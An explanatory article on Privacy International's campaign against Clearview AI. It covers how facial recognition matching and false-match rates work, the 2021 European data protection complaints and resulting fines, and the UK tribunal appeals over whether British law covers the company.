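# Gus Hosein and Privacy International's campaign against Clearview AI and live facial recognition

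## Gus Hosein, Privacy International and how facial recognition works

Gus Hosein is the executive director of Privacy International (PI), a London charity that campaigns against surveillance by governments and companies. In May 2021 PI and three partner organisations complained to five European data protection regulators about Clearview AI, a US company that copies photographs of faces from the web and sells searches of the resulting database, mostly to police. PI also wants British police to stop using live facial recognition, in which cameras compare every passing face with a list of people the police are looking for. Facial recognition is software that turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of other faces to find a match. The arguments over it are about the law and how that comparison works, including how often it goes wrong.

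### Hosein and his organisation

Hosein earned an honours mathematics degree from the University of Waterloo in Canada before he moved into policy, and he also has a PhD from the University of London, according to Privacy International's profile page *Gus Hosein*. His doctorate was in technology regulation, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2023), which appointed him to its advisory board that November. He taught for more than a decade at the London School of Economics, where he led research on identity systems (the cards, registers and biometric checks that states use to establish who someone is) and co-wrote a book on them, *Global Challenges for Identity Policy*. Biometrics are measurements of the body, such as a face, a fingerprint or a voice, that can identify a person.

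According to his profile, he has worked on technology and human rights for more than 25 years, including campaigns against the collection of biometrics, the registration of travellers at borders and the mass surveillance of financial data. He has also worked for institutions that collect such data. He evaluated projects for UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, and in March 2020 the British government invited him onto the ethics board for its Covid-19 contact-tracing app. Privacy International's *People* page still listed him as executive director in late November 2026.

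Hosein set out his view of biometrics in June 2018, in an article for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Writing for aid agencies, he described what he called the digital person, the records that institutions consult about someone. When agencies check who a person is, he wrote, "we look at their cards and, with increasing frequency, their biometrics", and no longer at the person. Institutions already used records to check what people said about themselves, as when an employer looks up a degree in a university's registry without telling the applicant. He expected records to later replace the person's account. An agency would not need to ask about family ties if it could read call logs, or about the route someone travelled if a phone company could supply the movements of their phone. After that, he expected agencies to draw on social media companies' data about people's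 interests and intentions.

Hosein argued that even at the earliest stage, institutions had started to treat people as digital without securing the data or properly verifying it, so that "the data speaks louder than the individual". He also objected that people cannot control what the automatic records of their calls and payments reveal, though he conceded that these records are almost always accurate. The article does not discuss facial recognition, but the same objection readily applies, since people generally have to show their faces in public.

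He also hosts Privacy International's *Technology Pill Podcast*. An episode from January 2021, *The end of privacy?*, discussed Clearview four months before the complaints, and whether the problem was specific to that company or systemic. Its notes pointed listeners to research on PimEyes, another face search engine, so the makers evidently did not think the problem was limited to Clearview.

PI's lawyers have spoken for it on Clearview. The press release announcing the complaints quoted Ioannis Kouvakas, then a legal officer, who said that extracting people's facial features and sharing them with police and companies "goes far beyond what we could ever expect as online users". His colleague Lucie Audibert said that Clearview wrongly treated the whole internet as a public forum where anyone can take anything. Tom West, who joined PI as a legal officer in 2023, spoke for it in 2025, after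 the dispute had reached the British courts. Kouvakas now coordinates PI's litigation.

The charity Privacy International (PI) gave 1990 as its founding year in its response to a consultation on surveillance cameras in England and Wales. It does research, litigation and advocacy, and its staff includes technologists, lawyers and a coordinator for its network of partner groups abroad. PI's research paper *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) opens with a chapter on facial recognition, then covers phone extraction (copying the contents of someone's phone), spyware and social media monitoring. The facial recognition chapter has sections on Brazil, on Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and on the United Kingdom, which gets the most pages. PI introduces itself there by saying that governments and corporations "are using technology to exploit us". PI is a party to the dispute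 over Clearview, so its descriptions of the company should be read with that in mind.

### How software matches faces

A search begins with detection. Software scans an image for regions that look like a face, crops each one and usually rotates it so the eyes are level. A neural network, a program trained on many example images, then converts the crop into a face template, a list of numbers that represents one face. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, uses the word "probe" for the template that someone searches with.

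A template typically holds a few hundred numbers. None of them need correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the width of a nose. Engineers train the network on many photographs of the same people until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software can then score any two templates, *a* and *b*, for similarity. A common measure treats each list as an arrow in space and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

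*s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the software reports the stored faces that score above it.

Some such threshold is unavoidable because two captures of one face never agree exactly. A 2021 post on the ICRC's blog contrasts this with passwords. A website can store a scrambled version of a password, known as a hash, and check whether a new entry produces the same hash. Biometrics do not allow this, since lighting, position, angle and even dust change the capture each time. The software has to accept captures that are similar but not identical, and the post gives the example of a system that counts two captures as a match if they are 95% the same. A match therefore means that two images are similar enough to pass the threshold. How good it is as evidence of identity depends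 on the threshold and on how many faces the software searched.

CIPPIC's glossary distinguishes verification, which tests a face against one claimed identity, from identification, which establishes who someone is. A passport gate does verification, making one comparison per traveller. A search to identify a stranger may take thousands or billions of comparisons, and each one could produce an error. The false match rate is the probability that images of two different people will score above the threshold for a match.

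Suppose, in an invented example, that police load 10,000 faces into a live system and that the false match rate is one in a million per comparison. The software compares each passer-by with all 10,000 faces. For someone who is not on the list, the chance of at least one false match is

*1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995*

or about 1%. If 50,000 such people walk past, some 500 of them trigger a false alert. At a false match rate of one in a billion, the expected number of false alerts is 0.5.

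If the crowd also includes ten people who are on the list, and the system catches them all, 10 out of about 510 alerts are correct at the looser setting, or 2%. At the stricter one, roughly 95% are. Even an error rate of one in a million would therefore make nearly all the alerts in this crowd wrong. A headline accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the size of the list, the size of the crowd and the number of wanted people likely to be in it. Police cannot simply keep raising the threshold, because a stricter setting also misses more of the people they are looking for, especially where the stored photograph is old or blurred.

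The example also assumes that errors affect everyone equally, which real systems do not guarantee. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how Hampshire officers arrested a man named Choudhury after facial recognition software flagged him as a possible suspect. He spent 10 hours in a cell waiting for Thames Valley Police officers to question him. They showed him an image of the suspect, another South Asian man. When he asked whether it looked anything like him, they laughed about the lack of resemblance. Thames Valley Police later acknowledged that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

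The arrest shows that having a person in the process is no protection if nobody compares the two faces until the interview, though one case can't show how common such errors are. It is close to what Hosein described in 2018, when he wrote of data that drowns out the individual.

### What Clearview sells

Clearview applies the same technique to photographs it gets by scraping, the automated copying of images and other data from public web pages. According to Privacy International, the company's scraper collects any image in which it detects a human face. Clearview then runs the faces through its own facial recognition software to build a biometric database, and sells police and private companies around the world access to it.

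A client who wants to identify someone uploads a photograph, perhaps a still from a security camera. The software computes a template from it, searches the stored templates and returns the matching images, with links to the pages where the scraper found them. The links are a large part of what the client pays for, because the linked page, such as a social media profile or a local news story, often names the person. Clearview therefore does not need to know anyone's name.

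A conventional police search covers people the police have already photographed, mostly after an arrest. Clearview's database can include anyone whose picture has appeared on a public web page, even if someone else posted it. PI says the company deliberately operated in secret until January 2020, when Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* revealed what it was doing.

In 2021 Clearview claimed to have "the largest known database of 3+ billion facial images". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, later put the figure at 30 billion and said law enforcement was the main user. One person may appear in many of these images. A larger database makes a search more likely to find the right person, but it also creates more opportunities for error. At an invented rate of one false match per billion comparisons, a search of 3 billion images of other people would produce about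 three false matches, and a search of 30 billion about 30. Clearview can set a stricter threshold or show clients only the highest scores, but someone still has to judge whether any of the results is the right person.

Retrospective facial recognition, which Clearview sells to the police, uses a stored photo or video to search for a person after the event. Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist, the set of faces police load for one deployment. The trade news site Biometric Update describes this as monitoring crowds and public places in real time, "ostensibly to identify known offenders". In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a phone to photograph a person and checks the face against a police database on the spot. This is close to a retrospective search, since it also uses a stored photograph, although one taken moments earlier.

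The two kinds of system intrude on different groups of people. A live system processes the face of everyone who passes the camera, while Clearview processes the faces of people who may never have been near a police investigation or in the country where the search takes place.

### The data protection law behind the complaints

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after Brexit, apply to personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. A photograph of a recognisable face is personal data, even if it is on a public website.

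The GDPR gives stronger protection to "special category" data, which include data about health, religion and political opinions. Biometric data also fall into this category when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely. According to another ICRC post, on the organisation's own biometrics policy, biometric data are sensitive in practice as well as in law. An ordinary photograph is not automatically biometric data under the GDPR. The stricter rules apply when software processes the face to identify the person, for example by computing a template. A search engine that displays a holiday picture is therefore in a different legal position from a company that extracts a template from it, even if both copied the same file.

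An organisation needs a lawful basis for handling personal data, and the GDPR lists six. Consent is the most familiar. Companies that have not asked for consent tend to rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own purposes against the interests and rights of the people concerned. For special category data, they must also meet one of a short list of exceptions, which include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". A business built on public web pages may struggle to rely on the second exception, because the person in a photograph is often not the one who posted it, and it is hard to argue that someone who publishes a portrait has also published the template later made from it.

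These duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. People can ask a controller whether it holds data about them and get a copy. In 2021, PI told people in the EU that they could use this right to find out whether Clearview held data on their face, and that they could ask the company to leave their biometric data out of its clients' searches.

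Police forces are controllers too, but the GDPR does not cover their criminal investigations. Those fall under a separate EU law, the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which lets police process biometric data to identify people only where strictly necessary. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has equivalent rules. Clearview is a private company whose main customers are police, and it has sold to them from outside Europe, so it is debatable which of these laws, if any, applies to it.

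Each country has a data protection authority to enforce the rules, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in Britain or the CNIL in France. The authority can investigate a company, fine it and order it to delete data or stop processing it. Anyone who believes a company has misused their data can complain to the authority without going to court.

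## The 2021 complaints against Clearview AI and what regulators decided

On 27 May 2021, four organisations complained about Clearview to data protection authorities in five countries. Privacy International filed with the ICO in Britain and the CNIL in France. The Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights filed in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece, and noyb, campaigner Max Schrems's privacy group, in Austria. All five authorities eventually found that Clearview had broken the law, and four of them fined it. According to noyb, the company has ignored the EU authorities. Clearview says its database has grown by tens of billions of images since the complaints.

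### Five complaints and the evidence behind them

Individuals had already complained about Clearview, and the authorities in Hamburg and Sweden had each taken enforcement action. In *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, Privacy International described these efforts as isolated and called for coordinated action on a problem that crosses borders.

The complainants could not take their case against Clearview to a single European regulator. A company with its main office in the EU usually deals with one lead authority, in the country where that office is, over processing that affects several countries, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. Clearview has no office in the EU, so the one-stop shop does not apply and each authority can act only for its own territory, according to the CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI*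 (2022). The filings therefore covered Britain and four of the EU's 27 member states.

Some of the evidence came from access requests, since the public cannot search Clearview's database. Marina Zacharopoulou, a lawyer and member of Homo Digitalis, asked the company in March 2021 what data it held on her, according to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*. She was not satisfied with the response, and Homo Digitalis complained on her behalf. The Austrian complainant learned from an access request that Clearview was processing his image.

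One woman in the French case waited more than four months, and Clearview agreed to respond only after seven letters. Clearview demanded a copy of her identity document, although she had already supplied a photograph and other identifying details. It eventually sent her the results of a search for her face, with a link to its privacy policy in place of the other information the law entitled her to. Even an incomplete reply like this helps a complainant, because it proves that the company holds the data and shows which web pages they came from.

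The Greek and Austrian decisions grew directly out of the coalition's complaints, but the other three investigations had different origins. The CNIL had received complaints from individuals since May 2020 and sent Clearview a questionnaire that October. The Italian authority, the Garante, acted on its own initiative after press reports, and also received four complaints and two alerts from organisations during 2021. The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) attributes the British case to a "proactive investigation", which the ICO conducted jointly with its Australian counterpart. Clearview was already answering the ICO's questions in July 2020.

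### What the complaints argued and what the authorities found

The GDPR covers a company with no base in the EU if it offers goods or services to people there, or if its processing is "related to" monitoring their behaviour there. IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI* reports that Clearview responded to the complaints by saying it "has never had any contracts with any EU customer" and was not available to any. This response addresses the offering of services but not behavioural monitoring. It also doesn't rule out free trials. The ICO found that five British law enforcement agencies had run about 721 searches, apparently without paying, before the Brexit transition ended.

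The CNIL reasoned that a Clearview search produces a profile of a person's behaviour, because the photographs and linked pages in the results may together reveal their habits, opinions or movements. It added that posting a photograph is itself behaviour, because it reflects a choice about how much of one's life to expose. Anyone who repeats the search later can see what has changed. The CNIL therefore treated even a single search as monitoring.

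This is a broad reading of "monitoring". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has cautioned that collecting or analysing people's data online does not automatically count as monitoring. The CNIL quoted that guidance and relied on the purpose of Clearview's tool, which is to single out a person by their face and gather information about them.

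The ICO reached the same result with a different argument. It divided Clearview's work into building the database and matching customers' photographs against it. It argued that customers do the monitoring when they use the results to find out who someone is and what that person has been doing, and that both of Clearview's activities are "related to" this monitoring because they exist to make it possible. Clearview objected that its customers' conduct could not bring it under the law, and that courts should read rules with effects abroad narrowly. The ICO replied that this would let a company avoid European regulators by basing itself somewhere with weaker protection while still scraping Europeans' data.

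The ICO also had to show that the database included people in Britain, since Clearview said it could not tell how many there were. The ICO relied partly on the trials, which would have been pointless without British faces to match. Some of them returned matches. It also cited the size of the database and noted that Clearview did nothing to exclude British residents.

The claim that face templates are special category data met the least resistance. The ICO held that the templates of both the stored faces and the face in a customer's photograph were special category biometric data, and Clearview did not dispute it. The Austrian authority, the DSB, reached the same view about the complainant's template, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). The CNIL also called the templates sensitive, but based its fine on other breaches.

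Clearview had not asked people for consent, so the complaints concentrated on whether it could claim a legitimate interest. The CNIL accepted that the company might have an economic interest in its database, but found that the intrusion into people's privacy outweighed it. People who post a photograph may expect strangers to look at it now and then, but the CNIL held that they cannot reasonably expect it to be used in facial recognition software, especially when most of them have never heard of the company. A photograph's public availability does not give everyone general permission to reuse it.

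The Garante likewise rejected legitimate interest as a basis, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022). The DSB weighed the complainant's privacy against what it called Clearview's purely commercial interests and found for the complainant.

Clearview could have argued that its processing served the police and victims of crime, who have an obvious interest in identifying suspects. The GDPR recognises the legitimate interests of third parties, so this would have been a stronger argument than one based on Clearview's own profits. The CNIL treated the processing as solely commercial regardless of who used the results. Clearview did not challenge this, because it submitted no defence to the committee that fined it. In Britain it contested only jurisdiction. The ICO concluded that Clearview evidently accepted that, if the law applied, any claim to have complied with it would be "hopeless".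 At least two regulators therefore never had to answer a defence on the merits, which makes the regulators' agreement less impressive.

The complaints also argued that Clearview could not rely on the exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The DSB and the ICO both found that no exception applied, and the ICO noted that Clearview had to prove that it met one and had not tried. The ICO addressed the issue more directly when it considered fairness, writing that other people post vast numbers of the photographs online and that someone who posts their own may later make it private. It saw no sign that Clearview would then delete its copy. The ICO did not have to decide whether publishing a photograph also publishes the template made from it.

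Under the purpose limitation rule, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. The Garante found that Clearview had breached this rule, and the DSB held that Clearview's purpose was completely different from the one for which the complainant's photographs had originally appeared. The ICO made no finding on purpose limitation, but it found that Clearview's processing was invisible to the people concerned, who would learn of it only if they came across the company's website or a news report. Greece's Hellenic DPA also found a breach of transparency, according to its *Imposition of fine on Clearview AI, Inc* (2022).

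The ICO also found problems beyond the complaints' main points. Clearview had no policy on how long to keep data and had never carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written risk analysis that the law requires before some kinds of processing. People who wanted to exercise their rights had to send Clearview another photograph of their face, which the ICO thought would put them off. Clearview had once let people in Britain ask to be left out of searches, but had since stopped.

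Finally, the complaints argued that police could not lawfully use Clearview under the Law Enforcement Directive, because no law provided for such an intrusive private database and using it was neither necessary nor proportionate. The fines did not settle this question. The ICO named the customer as a controller alongside Clearview for each search, but fined only Clearview. The French, Italian, Greek and Austrian authorities listed only breaches of the GDPR. Privacy International and its partners had noted in 2021 that Greek police denied working with the company.

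### The fines and orders

The authorities that fined Clearview also ordered it to stop processing the data of people in their countries and to delete the data it already had. The DSB ordered it to delete only one person's data.

| Country | Who complained | Date | Fine | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Privacy International | December 2021 | None | Stop processing and delete data within two months |
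| France | | October 2022 | €20 million | Comply within two months or pay €100,000 a day |
| France | | May 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for not complying |
| Italy | Hermes Center | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop, delete and appoint an EU representative |
| Greece | Homo Digitalis | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete |
| UK | Privacy International | November 2021 | Just over £17 million (provisional) | Stop and delete (provisional) |
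| UK | | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Stop, delete and offer no service to UK customers |
| Austria | noyb | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative |

The dates of the French order and penalty come from Privacy International. The CNIL itself dates the order to 26 November 2021, and it decided on the penalty in April 2023, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023).

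The euro fines total €65.2 million. Three of them are €20 million each, the GDPR's maximum for serious breaches unless a company's worldwide annual turnover exceeds €500 million, in which case the maximum is 4% of turnover. Clearview gave the CNIL no turnover figures, but the CNIL noted press reports that valued the company at €130 million in early 2021. The CNIL's first fine was about 15% of that valuation.

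In Britain, the ICO provisionally set a fine close to the fixed maximum of £17.5 million, then cut it by more than half. It said only that it had reconsidered the amount after receiving Clearview's objections. Clearview had argued, among other things, that the ICO estimated its turnover capriciously, although the company had refused to supply the figure. The ICO's policy was to start with any financial gain from the breach. It could not identify a specific gain, so it left that part out and set a sum just below the middle of the available range for the seriousness of the breach.

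The ICO called the breaches negligent, not deliberate. It accepted that Clearview seemed sincere in believing itself outside the law, but said the company should have recognised a very significant risk that the law applied. The ICO issued the deletion order in a separate enforcement notice. According to the law firm Willkie (2022), Clearview would have to complete an impact assessment and send it to the ICO before resuming any activity the notice prohibited.

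Austria's data protection authority, the DSB, gave the complainant a narrower victory. In noyb's *Clearview AI data use deemed illegal in Austria, however no fine issued* (2023), the group's lawyer Felix Mikolasch objected that everyone else in Austria was probably in the same position as the complainant, yet the DSB seemed to treat Clearview's processing as illegal only for those who complained.

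### Why enforcement has failed

In France, Clearview did not answer the CNIL's order or the reminders of March and April 2022. It sent no written reply to the report proposing a sanction, and nobody represented it at the hearing that October. The CNIL then imposed the €20 million fine and threatened a daily penalty. Clearview responded to the fine by denying that the regulator had jurisdiction, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. Clearview still did not comply. The further €5.2 million penalty equals 52 days at the daily rate.

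A data protection authority can fine a company, but if the company refuses to pay, the authority usually needs a court or another state body to seize money or property. In England, for instance, the ICO can recover a penalty through the County Court or the High Court, but this is of little use if the company has no assets in the country. The ICO understood that Clearview had no employees in Britain and that all its revenue went to the United States. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines, so a European regulator cannot rely on a New York court to collect one.

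The law requires companies such as Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, which is meant to reduce this problem. The Italian, Greek, Austrian and Dutch authorities found that Clearview had not done so. A representative would give regulators someone to contact, but would not necessarily hold any of the company's money.

By October 2025, the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch fines totalled roughly €100 million. They remained unpaid, and the authorities had found no way to enforce them, according to noyb's account in Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Clearview had not challenged the EU decisions in court, but it did appeal in Britain, where the ICO does not collect a penalty until all appeals have ended.

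There is no sign of mass deletion either. In May 2022 the ICO said that Clearview had deleted no images. The company claimed to have more than 3 billion images at the time of the complaints and more than 60 billion by October 2025, although these totals do not prove that it kept every European face.

Even a willing company might struggle to follow an order to delete the data of everyone in France or Italy. A scraped photograph may not show where its subject lives, and Clearview had told the ICO that it could not count the British residents in its database. The Austrian order should have been much easier to follow, because it concerned one man whose images Clearview had already found. Yet according to noyb's case log, the DSB was still asking in February 2025, 21 months after the order, whether Clearview had deleted his data.

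Clearview's absence from the European market may have limited the harm, but the fines did not cause that absence. The company told journalists in 2021, before any of these authorities had fined it, that it was not available to EU customers. The ICO accepted that Clearview's withdrawal from Britain had reduced the potential impact on people there, but pointed out that foreign police could still search for them and misidentify them.

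In September 2024, the Dutch authority announced another large fine, of €30.5 million. Clearview had ignored two people's access requests and had no EU representative, among other breaches, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The authority also issued four orders, with penalties of up to €5.1 million for non-compliance. Clearview did not file an objection, so it can no longer appeal, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). This makes the decision final but does not give the authority any assets to seize.

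In Austria, noyb went to court to get the general ban that the DSB had not ordered. The DSB argued that a complainant had no right to one. The court paused the case in April 2024 to await a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice on a related question. In January 2025, the Austrian court upheld noyb's appeal and told the DSB to decide again. As of May 2026, the last entry in noyb's log was from 17 February 2025, when noyb answered the DSB's questions and urged it to investigate a possible criminal offence.

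On 28 October 2025 noyb took that accusation to Austrian prosecutors itself, in a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties for breaches, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. If the prosecution succeeded, executives could face prison, and noyb says the risk would be greatest if they travelled to Europe. Prosecutors could also use EU-wide procedures, and Schrems said cross-border criminal procedures are run even for stolen bikes.

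The criminal complaint from noyb is only a request to investigate, and prosecutors still need to take it up. If they do, the case would not collect the existing fines, but it would give Clearview's managers a personal reason to care about European law. The €95.7 million in EU fines had apparently not made them care.

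## The court fight over whether British data protection law covers Clearview AI

Clearview ignored the European fines but contested the British one. On 29 June 2022, six weeks after the ICO fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data, the company appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions. Clearview disputed both the breaches and the ICO's power to act (its jurisdiction). The tribunal considered jurisdiction first. After more than four years and three hearings, the courts have still not settled it, so no British tribunal has yet decided whether Clearview broke the law.

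### Territorial and material scope

The ICO can regulate Clearview only if the company's processing falls within both the territorial and the material scope of the law. Territorial scope is where a law applies and to which companies, including those abroad. Because Clearview has no office in Britain, the ICO relied on Article 3(2)(b) of the GDPR, which covers processing "related to" monitoring people's behaviour within the territory.

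Material scope means the kinds of activity a law covers. Article 2(2)(a) excludes processing that forms part of an activity "outside the scope of Union law". National security is the standard example, since member states kept control of it when they gave the EU its powers.

This EU phrase still matters in Britain after Brexit because some of Clearview's processing took place while the EU's GDPR applied directly, and the UK GDPR keeps the same exclusion for foreign companies in a different article. The judges have treated the two laws as equivalent for this case. Both sides accept that the ICO cannot regulate foreign governments, but they disagree about whether it can regulate a private company that sells to them.

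### The 2023 ruling for Clearview

The First-tier Tribunal heard the case in November 2022 and ruled on 17 October 2023. *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the Upper Tribunal's decision on the ICO's later appeal, reproduces the First-tier Tribunal's reasoning. Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, gave unchallenged evidence that all the company's clients at the time did criminal law enforcement or national security work. They were in the United States and other countries, including Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic.

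The GDPR does not define behaviour, so the tribunal used the rule of thumb that a description of someone's behaviour will include a verb. Height, hair colour and name are not behaviour, but where people are, what they are doing and whom they associate with count. The sample search results in evidence showed, among other things, whether people smoked or drank, what they did for a living and whether police had arrested them. The tribunal held that a client who used Clearview to find out such things was monitoring behaviour, even with a single search. Using it only to identify someone would not have been enough.

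The tribunal found that Clearview itself did not monitor anyone, because computing face templates and storing similar ones close together was "an automated, mathematical exercise" that revealed nothing about what people did. But it found that this work was related to the clients' monitoring, which could not have happened without the database. It added that if the law covered only whoever did the monitoring, companies could avoid it by splitting the work between separate firms.

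The ICO won on territorial scope but lost on material scope. The tribunal reasoned that foreign governments' activities fall outside EU law and that Clearview's clients used its service for such activities. It concluded that Clearview's own processing fell outside the law too, so the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the enforcement notice.

This ruling is weakest where it moves from reasoning about Clearview's clients to a conclusion about Clearview itself. The Upper Tribunal found no explanation for this step in the decision and called the conclusion a non sequitur. Clearview had based its case at the 2022 hearing on territorial scope, so it won on an argument that was not its main one.

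### The ICO's appeal and Privacy International's intervention

In January 2025 the ICO got permission to appeal on four grounds. It argued that the First-tier Tribunal was wrong to place the clients' monitoring outside the scope of EU law, to place Clearview's own processing there, and to find that Clearview did no monitoring itself. It also argued that the tribunal had failed to consider separately the trials that British police ran in 2019 and 2020. In response, Clearview challenged the ruling against it on the territorial question.

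This wider dispute allowed PI to join the case as an intervener, an outside party that a court allows to make arguments in someone else's case. PI applied in April 2025. The judge accepted that its expertise on territorial jurisdiction would complement the ICO's, and allowed it 25 pages of written argument and half an hour to speak. PI also filed decisions against Clearview by the Greek, Austrian and Dutch regulators, but the Upper Tribunal did not rely on them because it would not admit new factual evidence.

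At the hearing that June, the parties disagreed about what "outside the scope of Union law" meant. The ICO said the phrase covered everything beyond the EU's powers, including the activities of foreign states. PI's barrister, Marie Demetriou, said it concerned only the division of powers between the EU and its members, not foreign states, which international law already protects. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, said it was meant to stop regulators from controlling foreign states through "the back door", by regulating the companies that work with them.

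Proops based much of her case on comity, the respect that states owe to one another's independence. British courts presume that Parliament does not mean to legislate for people abroad. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not make KBR, an American company with no presence in Britain, hand over documents held overseas. Proops also cited a judge's view that asserting authority over foreigners abroad is usually futile as well as objectionable. Clearview's unpaid fines in Europe lend some support to the point about futility.

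She argued that interfering with how a foreign state does its work is worse still. She called the police uploading a photograph and Clearview searching for a match "two sides of the same coin". An order against Clearview would change a tool that foreign police use to investigate crime in their own countries. This is Clearview's strongest argument, because the order could affect its clients in practice even if it did not name them.

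The Upper Tribunal rejected Clearview's argument on 6 October 2025. The judges said the presumption about laws abroad gave Clearview little help because Article 3(2) expressly applies to companies outside the territory. They also rejected the claim that Clearview's work merged with its clients', finding that each carried out its own task in turn, as in any other transaction where two parties exchange electronic data. Proops had also accepted that foreign states could carry out their functions without Clearview.

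### Why working for a state did not exempt Clearview

The judges adopted PI's reading of Article 2(2)(a). Proops herself had compared the EU to a members' club whose rules bind only those who join. The judges liked the comparison but thought it would be strange for a club's rules to include a provision about non-members.

They also relied on the EU's Court of Justice, which has repeatedly said that the exclusion must be read narrowly. In a Latvian case about a public register of drivers' penalty points, the court held that the GDPR covered road safety even though it is a task of the state. In Max Schrems's case over Facebook, it held that the GDPR covered a commercial transfer of data to the United States even if American security agencies might later process the data. The Facebook case is the closer precedent for Clearview, whose clients also use the results for their own purposes, although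 Facebook's transfer started inside the EU.

Proops objected that PI's reading made the exclusion redundant, since the EU's treaties already reserve national security to its member states. The judges replied that the exclusion could still reassure those states. They thought Clearview's own reading was harder to defend. Under that reading, the exclusion would have an effect only if the EU had chosen to exempt companies that international law allowed it to regulate, and the judges found no sign of that choice in the text.

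The ICO and PI agreed that their readings were "different paths up the same mountain". On either reading, Clearview could escape British data protection law only if the international rules that protect states also protected the company. Under Britain's State Immunity Act 1978, a separate body such as a company has immunity only when it exercises sovereign authority and the state would have been immune. Courts also extend immunity to a state's agents. In a 2007 case, a Canadian bank holding gold for Mongolia's central bank shared the central bank's immunity because it was acting as its agent.

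Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent, and claiming to be a state's agent to gain immunity would have been hard to reconcile with its argument that it was not involved in monitoring. In making that argument, it had stressed that it was independent of its clients and neither controlled nor knew what they did with its results. The judges found no authority that gives immunity to a private company selling services to a state independently and for profit.

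PI's wider concern was accountability. Police and security services may fall outside the GDPR, but in Europe the Law Enforcement Directive and human rights law apply to them. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* warns of "an untenable legal gap" if a company is exempt because it works for a state, and the state avoids oversight because it relies on the company. The Upper Tribunal did not rule on this, since it had already found the link between Clearview and its clients too weak for immunity.

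The ICO cannot regulate the American or Brazilian police who search Clearview's database. If it cannot regulate Clearview either, British data protection law does not protect people in Britain whose faces are in the database from those searches. Clearview would still be subject to law elsewhere. After a settlement in Illinois in May 2022, for example, it blocked searches of photographs that it could locate in that state, but this does not help people in Britain.

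### What counts as monitoring

The Upper Tribunal went further than the First-tier Tribunal on monitoring, finding that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, as its clients do. It held that behavioural monitoring can consist of automatically collecting, sorting and storing data, without anyone watching, so that someone can later use them to profile a person. The ICO's barrister gave the example of a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby. The judges agreed that this is monitoring even if nobody ever plays the recording, because the hotel records so that someone can look at the footage if necessary.

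Clearview argued that it organises its database by face, not behaviour. The judges thought this missed the point, because anyone who wanted to monitor people would organise the information by person. Clearview's scrapers search the web repeatedly, so the database may hold many pictures of someone from different times and places. They also collect accompanying text and any link to a social media profile.

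The hotel comparison isn't perfect, because a hotel films events as they happen in its own lobby, whereas Clearview copies photographs that someone has already published. The definition is also broad. It could cover a company whose own staff never look at anyone, though it does not cover every online archive, since the collector must have later profiling in mind.

The Court of Appeal had been more tentative in 2021, in a case that a businessman named Soriano brought against an American news site. It said that merely creating a collection of data about someone's behaviour "might not" amount to monitoring. The Upper Tribunal pointed out that this did not rule out the possibility that it could. The Court of Appeal had left the issue open because it was deciding only whether Soriano had an arguable claim.

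The Upper Tribunal also agreed with the First-tier Tribunal that Clearview's processing was "related to" its clients' monitoring. Proops conceded that on an ordinary reading of those words Clearview would be in "grave difficulty". She argued for a narrower reading, under which the law applies only to the organisation that does the monitoring.

The judges drew on the EDPB's guidelines, which give the example of a cloud company storing data for a health app. The app's owner monitors the users, and the cloud company's storage is related to that monitoring, so the GDPR covers both. Clearview objected that a cloud company follows its customer's instructions, whereas Clearview acts independently. The judges accepted that the facts differed, but said the example still showed how one organisation's processing could be related to another's monitoring.

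The ICO won on three of its four grounds, according to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025). Its complaint about the British police trials failed. Its success on the clients' status was limited because foreign states themselves remain exempt. According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal*, the First-tier Tribunal wrongly treated all the private-sector clients as exempt too, without enough evidence.

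A UK tribunal ruled that the ICO had the power to issue the fine and the enforcement notice against Clearview, but sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the ICO had been right to issue them. Biometric Update's headline, *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*, overstates this result. In December 2025, before the First-tier Tribunal had decided, Clearview got permission to go to the Court of Appeal.

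### The Court of Appeal hearing

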